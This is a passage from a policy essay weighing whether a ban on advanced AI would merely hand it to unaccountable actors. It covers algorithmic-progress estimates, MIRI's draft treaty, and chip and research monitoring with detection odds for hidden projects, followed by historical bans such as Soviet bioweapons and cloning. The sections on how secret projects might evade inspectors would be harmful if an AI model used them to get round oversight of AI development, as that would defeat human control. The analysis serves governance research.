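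MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. The author expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10, with an interval from 2 to 50.

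A hidden project could start from an existing model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training, and no government can recall a file that people around the world have downloaded. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of these models lagged the best models with private weights by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the real lag may be closer to eight months. A hidden project could therefore have a system less than a year behind the best publicly known one on the day a ban began.

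### Closing a hundredfold gap

Suppose advanced AI requires 100 times as much compute as a hidden project can gather. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year and the project's own compute stays the same, the gap closes in

log 100 / log *r*

years. The table gives the result for this gap and for two others.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Gap of 10 times | Gap of 100 times | Gap of 1,000 times |
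|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If inspectors kept a hidden project ten times smaller, they would delay it by about two years at the slowest of these rates and by less than a year at a factor of 16 a year. The project would catch up sooner if it could keep replacing its chips with newer ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the amount of work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. For a project limited only by its power supply, this would cut the 4.2 years to 2.9.

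If these rates continued under a ban, the deferral argument would be largely right about any project that could get within a factor of 100, because a ban on large training runs would delay it by a few years at most. But the rates come from a period when thousands of people did this research legally and shared many of their results.

### What a ban on research would change

Chip controls alone would not stop the research. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, which is more than most people own but too few for inspectors to detect reliably. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes much more compute, and many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at that stage.

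Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict research on algorithms. They argue in *Why a research ban?*, on their book's website, that if people could ever train a superintelligence on ordinary consumer computers, the measures needed to prevent it would become onerous and would fail sooner. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form an underground network. But they think a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies.

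They offer no evidence for the 0.1% figure, and the number of people it represents depends on the group it applies to. If 0.1% of the specialists carried on, that would be a few dozen people, but 0.1% of the world's software engineers would be tens of thousands. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, closing the hundredfold gap would take ten times as long. Progress would probably slow less, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate one another's work. If the rate of progress varied with the square root of effort, it would fall to about a third of its former level.

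| Yearly fall in the requirement before the ban | Research at full speed | At a third of the speed | At a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 13 years | 42 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 8 years | 26 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 5 years | 17 years |

These slower rates hold only if humans do the research. A criminal law deters people who have careers and families to lose, but an AI system that could do the research would have neither, and its owner could copy it. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. A hidden project would then need far fewer specialists, so a ban would be easier to enforce if it began before AI systems could do this work.

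### Why figures from open competition may not carry over

Even with capable staff, a hidden project might also progress more slowly than the measured rates, because the highest estimates are for catching up, which is easier when someone else is ahead. One common method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. A hidden project could use distillation to copy the best systems that existed before the ban, but not to go beyond them, because there would be no better system to copy. MIRI's factor of 16 to 60 is therefore a better guide to how soon outsiders could match today's systems than to how soon they could build advanced AI.

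Some improvements also help large projects more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from running a few good designs at larger and larger scale, which a project with a fixed stock of chips could not do. Epoch AI finds this plausible but warns that the study extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

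Epoch AI thinks better data may explain even more of the progress than better algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, much of it from specialist suppliers. A hidden project could not openly buy from these suppliers, though it could use data that was already public.

This suggests that a hidden project would progress more slowly than the open field has, but a slower average pace doesn't rule out a sudden breakthrough. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of progress at a factor of three a year. The treaty also warns that a completely different approach to AI might need very little compute, in which case controls on chips would achieve almost nothing. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, so holding compute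 constant would not necessarily stop capabilities from improving.

### What an enforceable agreement would involve

The United States and China would lead MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict chips and research. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems, and developers could still build specialized ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

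These limits are fairly consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s, busy half the time, would take about two years to reach the amount of training compute that is illegal, although they would pass the amount that requires approval in about a week. But the drafters acknowledge that the limits would have to tighten as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three a year, then after three years 16 chips could do what took more than 400 when the treaty began. To keep the same protection, governments would have to monitor people who owned a single chip. The drafters consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable, even if it were possible. They would restrict research because better algorithms could otherwise keep raising capabilities, even under a limit on compute.

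Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, inspections and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. Scher lists 28 ways to monitor research, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare their work, Scher prefers automated review of their code, with human inspectors looking only at what it flags. Inspectors could also check training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. These checks would also keep a secret project from using the largest sites.

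Studies suggest that governments could check compliance with rules on AI development more easily at sites they know about than at hidden ones. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that such checks in data centres appear possible within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. Some of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes monitoring devices that governments could add to existing hardware, but these are still only a design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites through inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images, but says that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site with strong security.

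The people who propose these measures also have doubts about them. MIRI's drafters think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could weaken it and nobody can predict how well enforcement would work. They say leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research, and leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. That is a serious gap, because inspectors and researchers both need to know what is forbidden before the limits can work.

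### Small groups

The terrorists, criminals and hackers who appear in many versions of the deferral argument are the least likely to succeed, at least in the early years. A group that used only 16 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, so it would need eight years to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training by the same methods.

Nobody knows how much compute advanced AI requires, but suppose it is the 7 × 10²⁷ operations that New Carlisle could perform in 100 days. The group would need about 14,000 times more compute than it has to perform that many in a year. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, the gap would close in about nine years, or 27 if a research ban cut progress to a third of its speed. If the requirement fell by a factor of 16 each year, the gap would close in about three and a half years, or 11 under a research ban. A criminal organization with more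 money might buy more chips, but it would also have to recruit people with rare skills and employ them for years without any of them informing on it.

So Kurzweil's fear that a ban would give terrorists a monopoly looks misplaced if the ban lasts a decade and stops most research, but more reasonable if it lasts fifty years or doesn't restrict research on algorithms.

### Companies

Today's AI companies have the chips, staff and knowledge to build advanced AI, but they would find it hardest to work in secret. Governments know who they are and where their largest sites are. Hundreds of employees might have to keep quiet about an illegal training run, and any one of them could report it for a reward. A company that tried would also lose the investors and customers who pay for its research.

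Many data centres belong to a different company from the one that trains AI in them, which gives governments another way to detect a hidden project. In a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, Weijers, Veld and Baker found that American companies operated 48% by investment value. A US law requiring operators to watch for illegal training could therefore reach well beyond American territory.

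A company is more likely to exceed the limits while claiming to do permitted work. It might describe a new training method as a routine product update, and its own managers might believe this. Scher suggests that inspectors could work full-time inside such companies, as inspectors already do at American nuclear power plants. They would not need to catch every violation, because a company would have trouble running a large project if it had to keep passing off advanced research as product work. A company protected by a government would have a much better chance, but it would then be part of a state project.

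### States

A state could supply almost everything that a small group lacks. It could build and power a data centre, classify the work and protect its staff from prosecution. China already makes some of its own AI chips. A state might also steal what it could not develop. Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. Scher also considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and states are best able to build them.

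MIRI estimates that if the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up with the current frontier in a couple of years. It proposes responding with export controls and sanctions, and ultimately with measures to disrupt the project. A state that joined the treaty and cheated would have to hide its project from inspectors and other members' intelligence agencies. Any member could also leave the treaty openly and use the chips on its territory, because MIRI's draft leaves existing chips in service. Destroying the chips might delay such a state by a decade or more, but everyone would lose the AI services that depend on them.

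The longer a secret project takes, the more likely it is to be detected. Suppose a state needs *t* years to close the hundredfold gap, and inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding the project and stopping it. The chance that the project lasts long enough to succeed is 0.7ᵗ.

| Yearly fall in the requirement before the ban | Chance of success with research at full speed | With research at a third of the speed |
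|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 22% | 1% |
| 6 times | 40% | 6% |
| 16 times | 55% | 15% |

In the earlier example, a ban lowered the risk as long as *q* stayed below 25%, and four of these six results meet that limit. A ban on research helps in two ways, because it slows the project and gives inspectors more years to find it. The 30% is only an assumption, and if inspectors had a 10% chance of finding the project each year, the figures in the top row would rise to 64% and 25%. More projects would also raise the total. If two independent projects each had a 22% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. But *q* is lower if states may decide not to try, for fear of the technology or the penalties.

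*q* is therefore close to 1 only if states are determined, detection is poor and progress is fast. For it to be close to zero, inspectors would have to find most secret state projects within a few years, and no one has shown that they can.

### What would settle the question

The most important unknown is how much compute advanced AI requires, and nobody can safely measure that by building it. Other questions can be studied now. Epoch AI suggests repeating the experiments on algorithms at larger scale and studying how progress changes when researchers are short of compute. The leading companies already have useful records of which of their improvements came from small experiments and which worked only at full scale. Independent tests of how well AI systems can do AI research unaided would show how much longer a hidden project would depend on rare human experts.

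Governments could test detection before signing an agreement. Two countries could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips inspectors found, and publish the share that was missing. An agency could also search its own country for data centres whose locations another agency had withheld. If such trials showed that inspectors could account for 99.9% of the world's chips instead of 99%, about 20,000 H100s would be missing instead of 200,000. This would delay a project that depended on those chips by about two years if research progress cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, or by six to seven years if a ban on research had slowed that progress to a third of its speed.

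## What earlier bans and moratoria achieved

Nobody yet knows how well inspectors could find a forbidden AI project, but governments and scientists have restricted other dangerous technologies. According to the deferral argument, some people will carry on after a ban, they will answer to hardly anyone, and one of them will eventually succeed. This happened almost exactly as predicted after one ban, but after others, few people or none carried on.

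### Biological weapons

The prediction that a ban would only leave a technology to a few actors was most accurate for biological weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing them, and the country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had given up its own programme, proposed a treaty. According to Milton Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union left both out of the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer such weapons.

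At the end of 1971, shortly before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, spread across three ministries and a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat. Soviet scientists tried to genetically engineer germs to be hardier, deadlier and resistant to antibiotics. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents with the means to deliver them, and reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. The treaty did nothing to delay the technology in the Soviet Union. It bound the countries that kept their word while a secretive government continued, which is the result Max More expected from partial relinquishment.

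But the programme was older than the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, traces it back to about 1928. He thinks the government expanded it partly because Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind in genetic engineering, presented the field as a military need to get money for it. Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. The KGB told scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its work, so they had to do the same.

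The United States may have encouraged this belief. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent until 1971 to tell the Soviets, falsely, that a secret American programme still existed. Nobody knows whether the story influenced the Soviet decision, but Soviet scientists did hear a false version of the claim that others will do it anyway. Inspections might have shown them the truth, although their government probably would not have signed a treaty that required inspections.

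### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) later showed that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running four kilometres downwind from the facility, and that farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

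The Russian government compensated the families of 68 people, and Wampler and Blanton give the death toll as at least 68. Meselson and colleagues removed three of those names because tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66. Early press reports had cited a thousand deaths.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told *Frontline* that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards Sverdlovsk. That estimate seems too high. At a factory nearly three kilometres downwind, 1% to 2% of the workers fell ill. At that rate, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases if everyone in the city had breathed the same dose, and the plume was so narrow that it would have missed most of the city.

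Secrecy made the accident worse. The military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might otherwise have saved more people. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. The government then moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where, according to Wampler and Blanton, scientists developed a strain three times as lethal. In an open programme, such an accident would probably have led to an inquiry and perhaps a closure.

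It is harder to say how much of the secrecy the ban caused. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet government classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because international law was about to forbid it, which supports Kurzweil's fear that bans lead people to work in secret. But Soviet germ research was secret and dangerous long before the treaty. In the 1930s a scientist who had caught plague while working on a vaccine travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died.

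The outside world learned of the accident slowly. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a rumour in October 1979, and American analysts then found roadblocks and decontamination trucks in satellite pictures from that spring. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, found that explanation plausible and said so at a Senate hearing in 1989. He changed his mind only after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993.

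Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* explains that defectors revealed the full size of the Soviet programme in 1989 and 1992. Leitenberg writes that American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but three military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes considerable uncertainty about what Russia dismantled.

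The Soviet Union broke the ban for about 17 years, on a huge scale and with carelessness that killed people, but this did not let it decide anything for the rest of the world. Its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, and the country collapsed while the programme was still running. The case supports the claim that a few unaccountable people will carry on despite a ban, but not the assumption that whoever succeeds first decides for everyone.

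### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people expected, though More treated their spread as proof that relinquishment fails. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) recounts that he then spoke of as many as 25 during the 1970s. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier remark in which he expected 10, 15 or 20 by 1964. There are nine today, up from about seven in 1975, a count that includes India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never admitted to having any.

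Kennedy was arguing for limits on nuclear weapons, so he had a reason to stress the worst case. The number of states that tried to build them is a better measure. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* finds that 31 states at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. More than half of the states that launched a programme therefore succeeded, which fits the deferral argument, but about two-thirds of the 31 never acquired weapons.

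The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Four more states have built them since. India, South Africa and Pakistan did so outside the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

South Africa's government revealed in 1993 that it had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret programme while international inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and then dismantled it. Taiwan closed its programme in 1988 under American pressure, after one of its nuclear scientists defected. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, soon after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for its centrifuges.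 Governments learned less about these programmes from routine inspections than from a confession, a war, a defector and intelligence work, which fits Scher's expectation that whistleblowers and spies would be the best way to find secret AI projects.

There is little evidence that the hidden bomb programmes were less safe than the legal ones. The worst known accident at a nuclear weapons plant, the 1957 explosion of a waste tank in the Urals, happened in a Soviet programme that was secret but broke no treaty. Like the plague deaths in Moscow, it suggests that secrecy can be dangerous with or without a ban.

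The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an article on the history site Bunk, compares the treaty in its early years to "a white picket fence", because it lacked effective verification and many important states stayed out. American promises to defend allies also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want nuclear weapons.

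Civil nuclear power may also have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that reactors give a state some of the skills it needs for a bomb, but make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Much of this results from policies introduced by people who feared that reactors would spread the bomb, so their prediction may have been partly self-defeating, as may Kennedy's. A treaty on AI could create a similar deterrent by letting members keep a profitable, supervised industry that they would lose if they cheated.

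Governments never managed to give up nuclear weapons altogether. Under the American Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson researchers draw is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This would apply to an AI treaty that the United States proposed while it was ahead.

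### Gene-edited and cloned babies

Trying to clone a person or edit an embryo's genes is easier to hide than building a nuclear bomb, because it takes a small team with a laboratory and a fertility clinic rather than rare materials and large factories. Bans on cloning and embryo editing were still not the first to fail, so a ban does not always fail when the forbidden work is easy to hide.

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then outlawed the cloning of babies, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal law against it. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned girl but never offered proof. There has been no confirmed case of a cloned human in the almost 30 years since Dolly was announced.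 But work on animals continued, and in 2018 Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys by the method that produced Dolly.

The ban on editing the genes of future children did fail once. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such editing since 2003 but set no specific criminal penalty. A journalist had found the experiment in a public register of clinical trials, where He Jiankui had entered it. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

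He Jiankui's work was careless as well as forbidden. He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to stop an infected father from passing on the virus. The changes he made did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody knew what they would do. Investigators also found that he had forged his ethical approval. An open review would probably have stopped the experiment, so the case supports the claim that people who defy a ban take less care. But his experiment did not lead others to do the same, and there has been no confirmed birth of a gene-edited child outside it.

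Both bans may have held mainly because few people wanted to break them. A cloned child offers no profit and takes 20 years to grow up, most attempts to clone animals fail, and a scientist gets no credit for a result that has to stay secret. He Jiankui was caught because he wanted the credit. A hidden AI system could be valuable to its owner even if nobody else knew about it, so its developer might not need recognition.

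### A pause that ended by design

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One of their worries was that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more securely laboratories had to contain it, and a few kinds of experiment remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, and within a few years companies were using the technique to make human insulin.

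Scientists seem to have respected the pause, which lasted about seven months. This was easy because few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly anyone was making money from them yet, and scientists expected the pause to be short. The research has caused no known disaster since, but many biologists later decided they had overestimated the danger, so the pause may not have prevented anything.

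The pause also bound only scientists who worked in the open. The Soviet weapons programme was trying to develop antibiotic-resistant germs, which were among the things Berg and his colleagues had asked people not to make. If the danger had been an accident that could destroy humanity, a pause among conscientious scientists would have removed only part of that danger.

Asilomar is still the best precedent for a moratorium that people lift once they have agreed on safety rules, but the scientists there never had to get rival governments to agree on when it was safe to resume. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) looks at how earlier treaties end, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole agreement, and they mostly explain how a single state can leave. Diplomats drafting a conditional moratorium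 on AI would therefore have no earlier treaty to follow when writing its most important clause, the one that says when the moratorium ends.

### Nuclear power

Countries can also slow a technology without forbidding it. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Nuclear power was legal throughout, but stricter safety rules made plants slower and more expensive to build. There were other causes too. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, high interest rates made large projects harder to finance, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned many people against the industry.

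The research organization AI Impacts includes nuclear power in its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It estimates that some countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by not pursuing it. It attributes their restraint to political decisions, accidents that served as warnings, and local protests that grew into national movements.

No secret nuclear power industry appeared, because nobody can sell electricity to a city in secret. Other countries, such as France and later China, kept building reactors openly. The nuclear case weakens the claim that commercial motives always overcome restrictions, but it also partly supports More's complaint that regulation can gradually become a ban. However, utilities could burn coal or gas instead, and advanced AI may have no such substitute.

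### The cases side by side

| Restriction | Who carried on | Delay | Was hidden work less safe? | How it came to light | Effect on the deferral argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, banned from 1975 | The Soviet Union, in secret | None there; an end to the American programme | Yes, 66 to 68 deaths at Sverdlovsk | Rumours, defectors, then Yeltsin | Supports the claim that a few unaccountable actors carry on |
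| Nuclear weapons, restricted from 1970 | Four states succeeded; Iraq, Libya and Taiwan did not | Decades for most states | Little evidence | Tests, defectors, intelligence, war, a confession | Supports eventual success by someone; weakens the claim that bans achieve nothing |
| Gene-edited babies, forbidden in China from 2003 | He Jiankui | No other confirmed births | Yes | A trials register and a journalist | Supports the claim about carelessness; weakens the idea that one breach decides for everyone |
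| Cloned babies, banned in many countries | No confirmed case | Almost 30 years so far | No evidence | Nothing confirmed | Weakens the claim that someone always carries on |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, paused 1974–75 | Apparently no open laboratory | About seven months | No evidence | Not applicable | Weakens the claim for short pauses with an agreed end |
| Nuclear power, regulated in the United States | Other countries, openly | Over 30 years without approval for a new American reactor | No hidden work | Not applicable | Weakens the claim that commercial motives always win |

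The bans held best when few people had a strong reason to break them. The two weapons bans, where a government might think its survival was at stake, had the most determined violators. Companies want advanced AI for profit and governments want it for military use, so a ban on it would probably hold less well than the record on cloning suggests.

### Studies of technological restraint

Six cases are a small sample, and some researchers have tried to collect more. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed. They include fracking, geoengineering and several kinds of medical research. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that the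 economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

AI Impacts, where Grace published this essay, uses a stricter rule in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms to others. The rule excludes a company that gives up a product because it might lose money. By October 2023, the project's researchers had investigated three cases and listed 11 more as plausible. The three were nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

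AI Impacts estimates the value of challenge trials during the COVID-19 pandemic at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives saved. If that is even roughly right, restraint can hold against enormous incentives, but it can also kill people, as More said. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes restraint more loosely, including cases in which people went ahead with hesitation or caution. By that description, a slower and safer AI industry would also count as restraint.

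Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected far more cases, with about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), written for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, also uses a much broader criterion, covering promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whatever the reason. The candidates range from radiological weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft to mechanized sawmills, which people in England neglected because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. The sawmill case shows that a technology can wait a long time despite its economic value, but it offers little evidence about deliberate restraint.

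Neither collection shows how often restraint works, because the researchers looked for technologies that people had not pursued and so did not count failed attempts at restraint. The cases can still show something about how restraint succeeds. Bleek's study is more useful for estimating how often it does, because he started with every state known to have considered the bomb and then counted how many got it.

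### What the record leaves out

The record of known cases leaves out secret programmes that nobody has found. In 1978 a historian would probably have called the Biological Weapons Convention a success, since the Soviet Union was hiding its violations. Nuclear programmes are harder to hide because states usually test their weapons and other countries can detect the explosions. A secret germ laboratory may go undetected unless there is an accident or someone talks. The record therefore makes bans look more effective than they are, especially bans on work that is easy to hide.

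Maas points out that people remember the dangerous weapons that governments built and mostly forget those that were never built. This can make restraint look rarer than it was, as can assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But some abandoned technologies really were impractical, and it is often hard to tell whether engineers gave up for moral reasons or because the idea was bad. Counting all of them as examples of restraint would make it look more common than it was, and nobody knows which error is larger.

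AI also differs from the earlier cases in commercial value. Maas thinks people have found it easier to give up technologies that take a long time to pay off and have no profitable uses along the way. A partly developed nuclear-powered aircraft has no commercial value, whereas companies already make money from the small, useful steps towards advanced AI that Drexler described. The closest earlier case is the American nuclear industry, a working business that regulators slowed down over many years and never had to close all at once.

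AI falls between nuclear and biological weapons in its material needs. Inspectors can look for the chips and power that training requires, but anyone can copy the finished system, as they could a germ culture. So the history of nuclear weapons control may be the better guide to whether a hidden project could train such a system, and the history of biological weapons control to whether anyone could contain it afterwards.

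The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence may be how much it matters if even one actor gets past a ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks impressive judged by the number of nuclear states, which is nine rather than the 25 Kennedy warned of. But India, which was not one of the five permitted states, tested a device within about four years of the treaty taking effect. The world could live with a few more nuclear powers, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

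But other countries had already built a bomb, so India's government knew that one would work, and scientists had published much of the physics. A ban on superintelligence would begin before anyone had built one, so outsiders could not be sure that it was possible or which method to use. Human cloning is closer to AI, because nobody has shown that it can produce a healthy child. But success with sheep and monkeys has made it look more feasible, and progress in permitted AI research could do the same for superintelligence.

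## Does a ban concentrate power more than open competition does?

The last premise of the deferral argument is that a wider public, rather than a few unaccountable actors, should decide whether and how to build advanced AI. Someone who uses this premise against a ban has to show that open development lets more people decide than a ban would. In late 2026, very few people make that decision.

### Who decides now

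According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta have openly said they are racing towards expert-level or superhuman AI. Chinese developers are some months behind. If about twenty directors and executives at each US company have real influence over what it trains and releases, about a hundred people make the most important choices about advanced AI in the United States.

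AI companies make many of their decisions about releasing models in private. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, only to a vetted group of defensive partners, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In September OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

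These decisions were cautious and probably good. But OpenAI chose who would have the strongest hacking tools, and therefore who would have to defend themselves without those tools. The public would have had no more say if the company had decided to release everything.

Outsiders have some influence. The US government has delayed a few releases, and employees can resign and speak out. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said he had turned down jobs at other AI companies because of "severe concerns about the concentration of power these labs represent", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But the companies' money also reaches the politicians who might restrain them. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that political committees with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic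 have spent more than $55 million on the 2026 elections.

Under open competition, a company also doesn't need anyone else's agreement to launch a system, and hardly anyone can prevent the launch. Suppose five companies could each launch a dangerous system, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company launches is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If three of the five had to agree first, it would be about 6%. Requiring agreement could also block a safe system, if three companies wrongly judged it dangerous. With the same error rate, this would happen about 6% of the time, whereas open competition would almost never block a safe system. Real companies use similar methods and read the same research, so their mistakes would overlap and the difference between the two arrangements would be smaller.

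### What the enforcers of a ban would control

In his essay for the Extropy Institute, Max More mentioned a further objection to relinquishment, that in practice it would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. He left the argument for a separate response, but said that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He also listed ways authorities had restricted knowledge in the past, including book burning and state control of science.

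Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop scientists from publishing new AI algorithms, so More's concern about forbidden knowledge has some basis, although nobody in this debate proposes burning books.

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September 2026 shows more concretely how a ban could be enforced. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had set safety rules.

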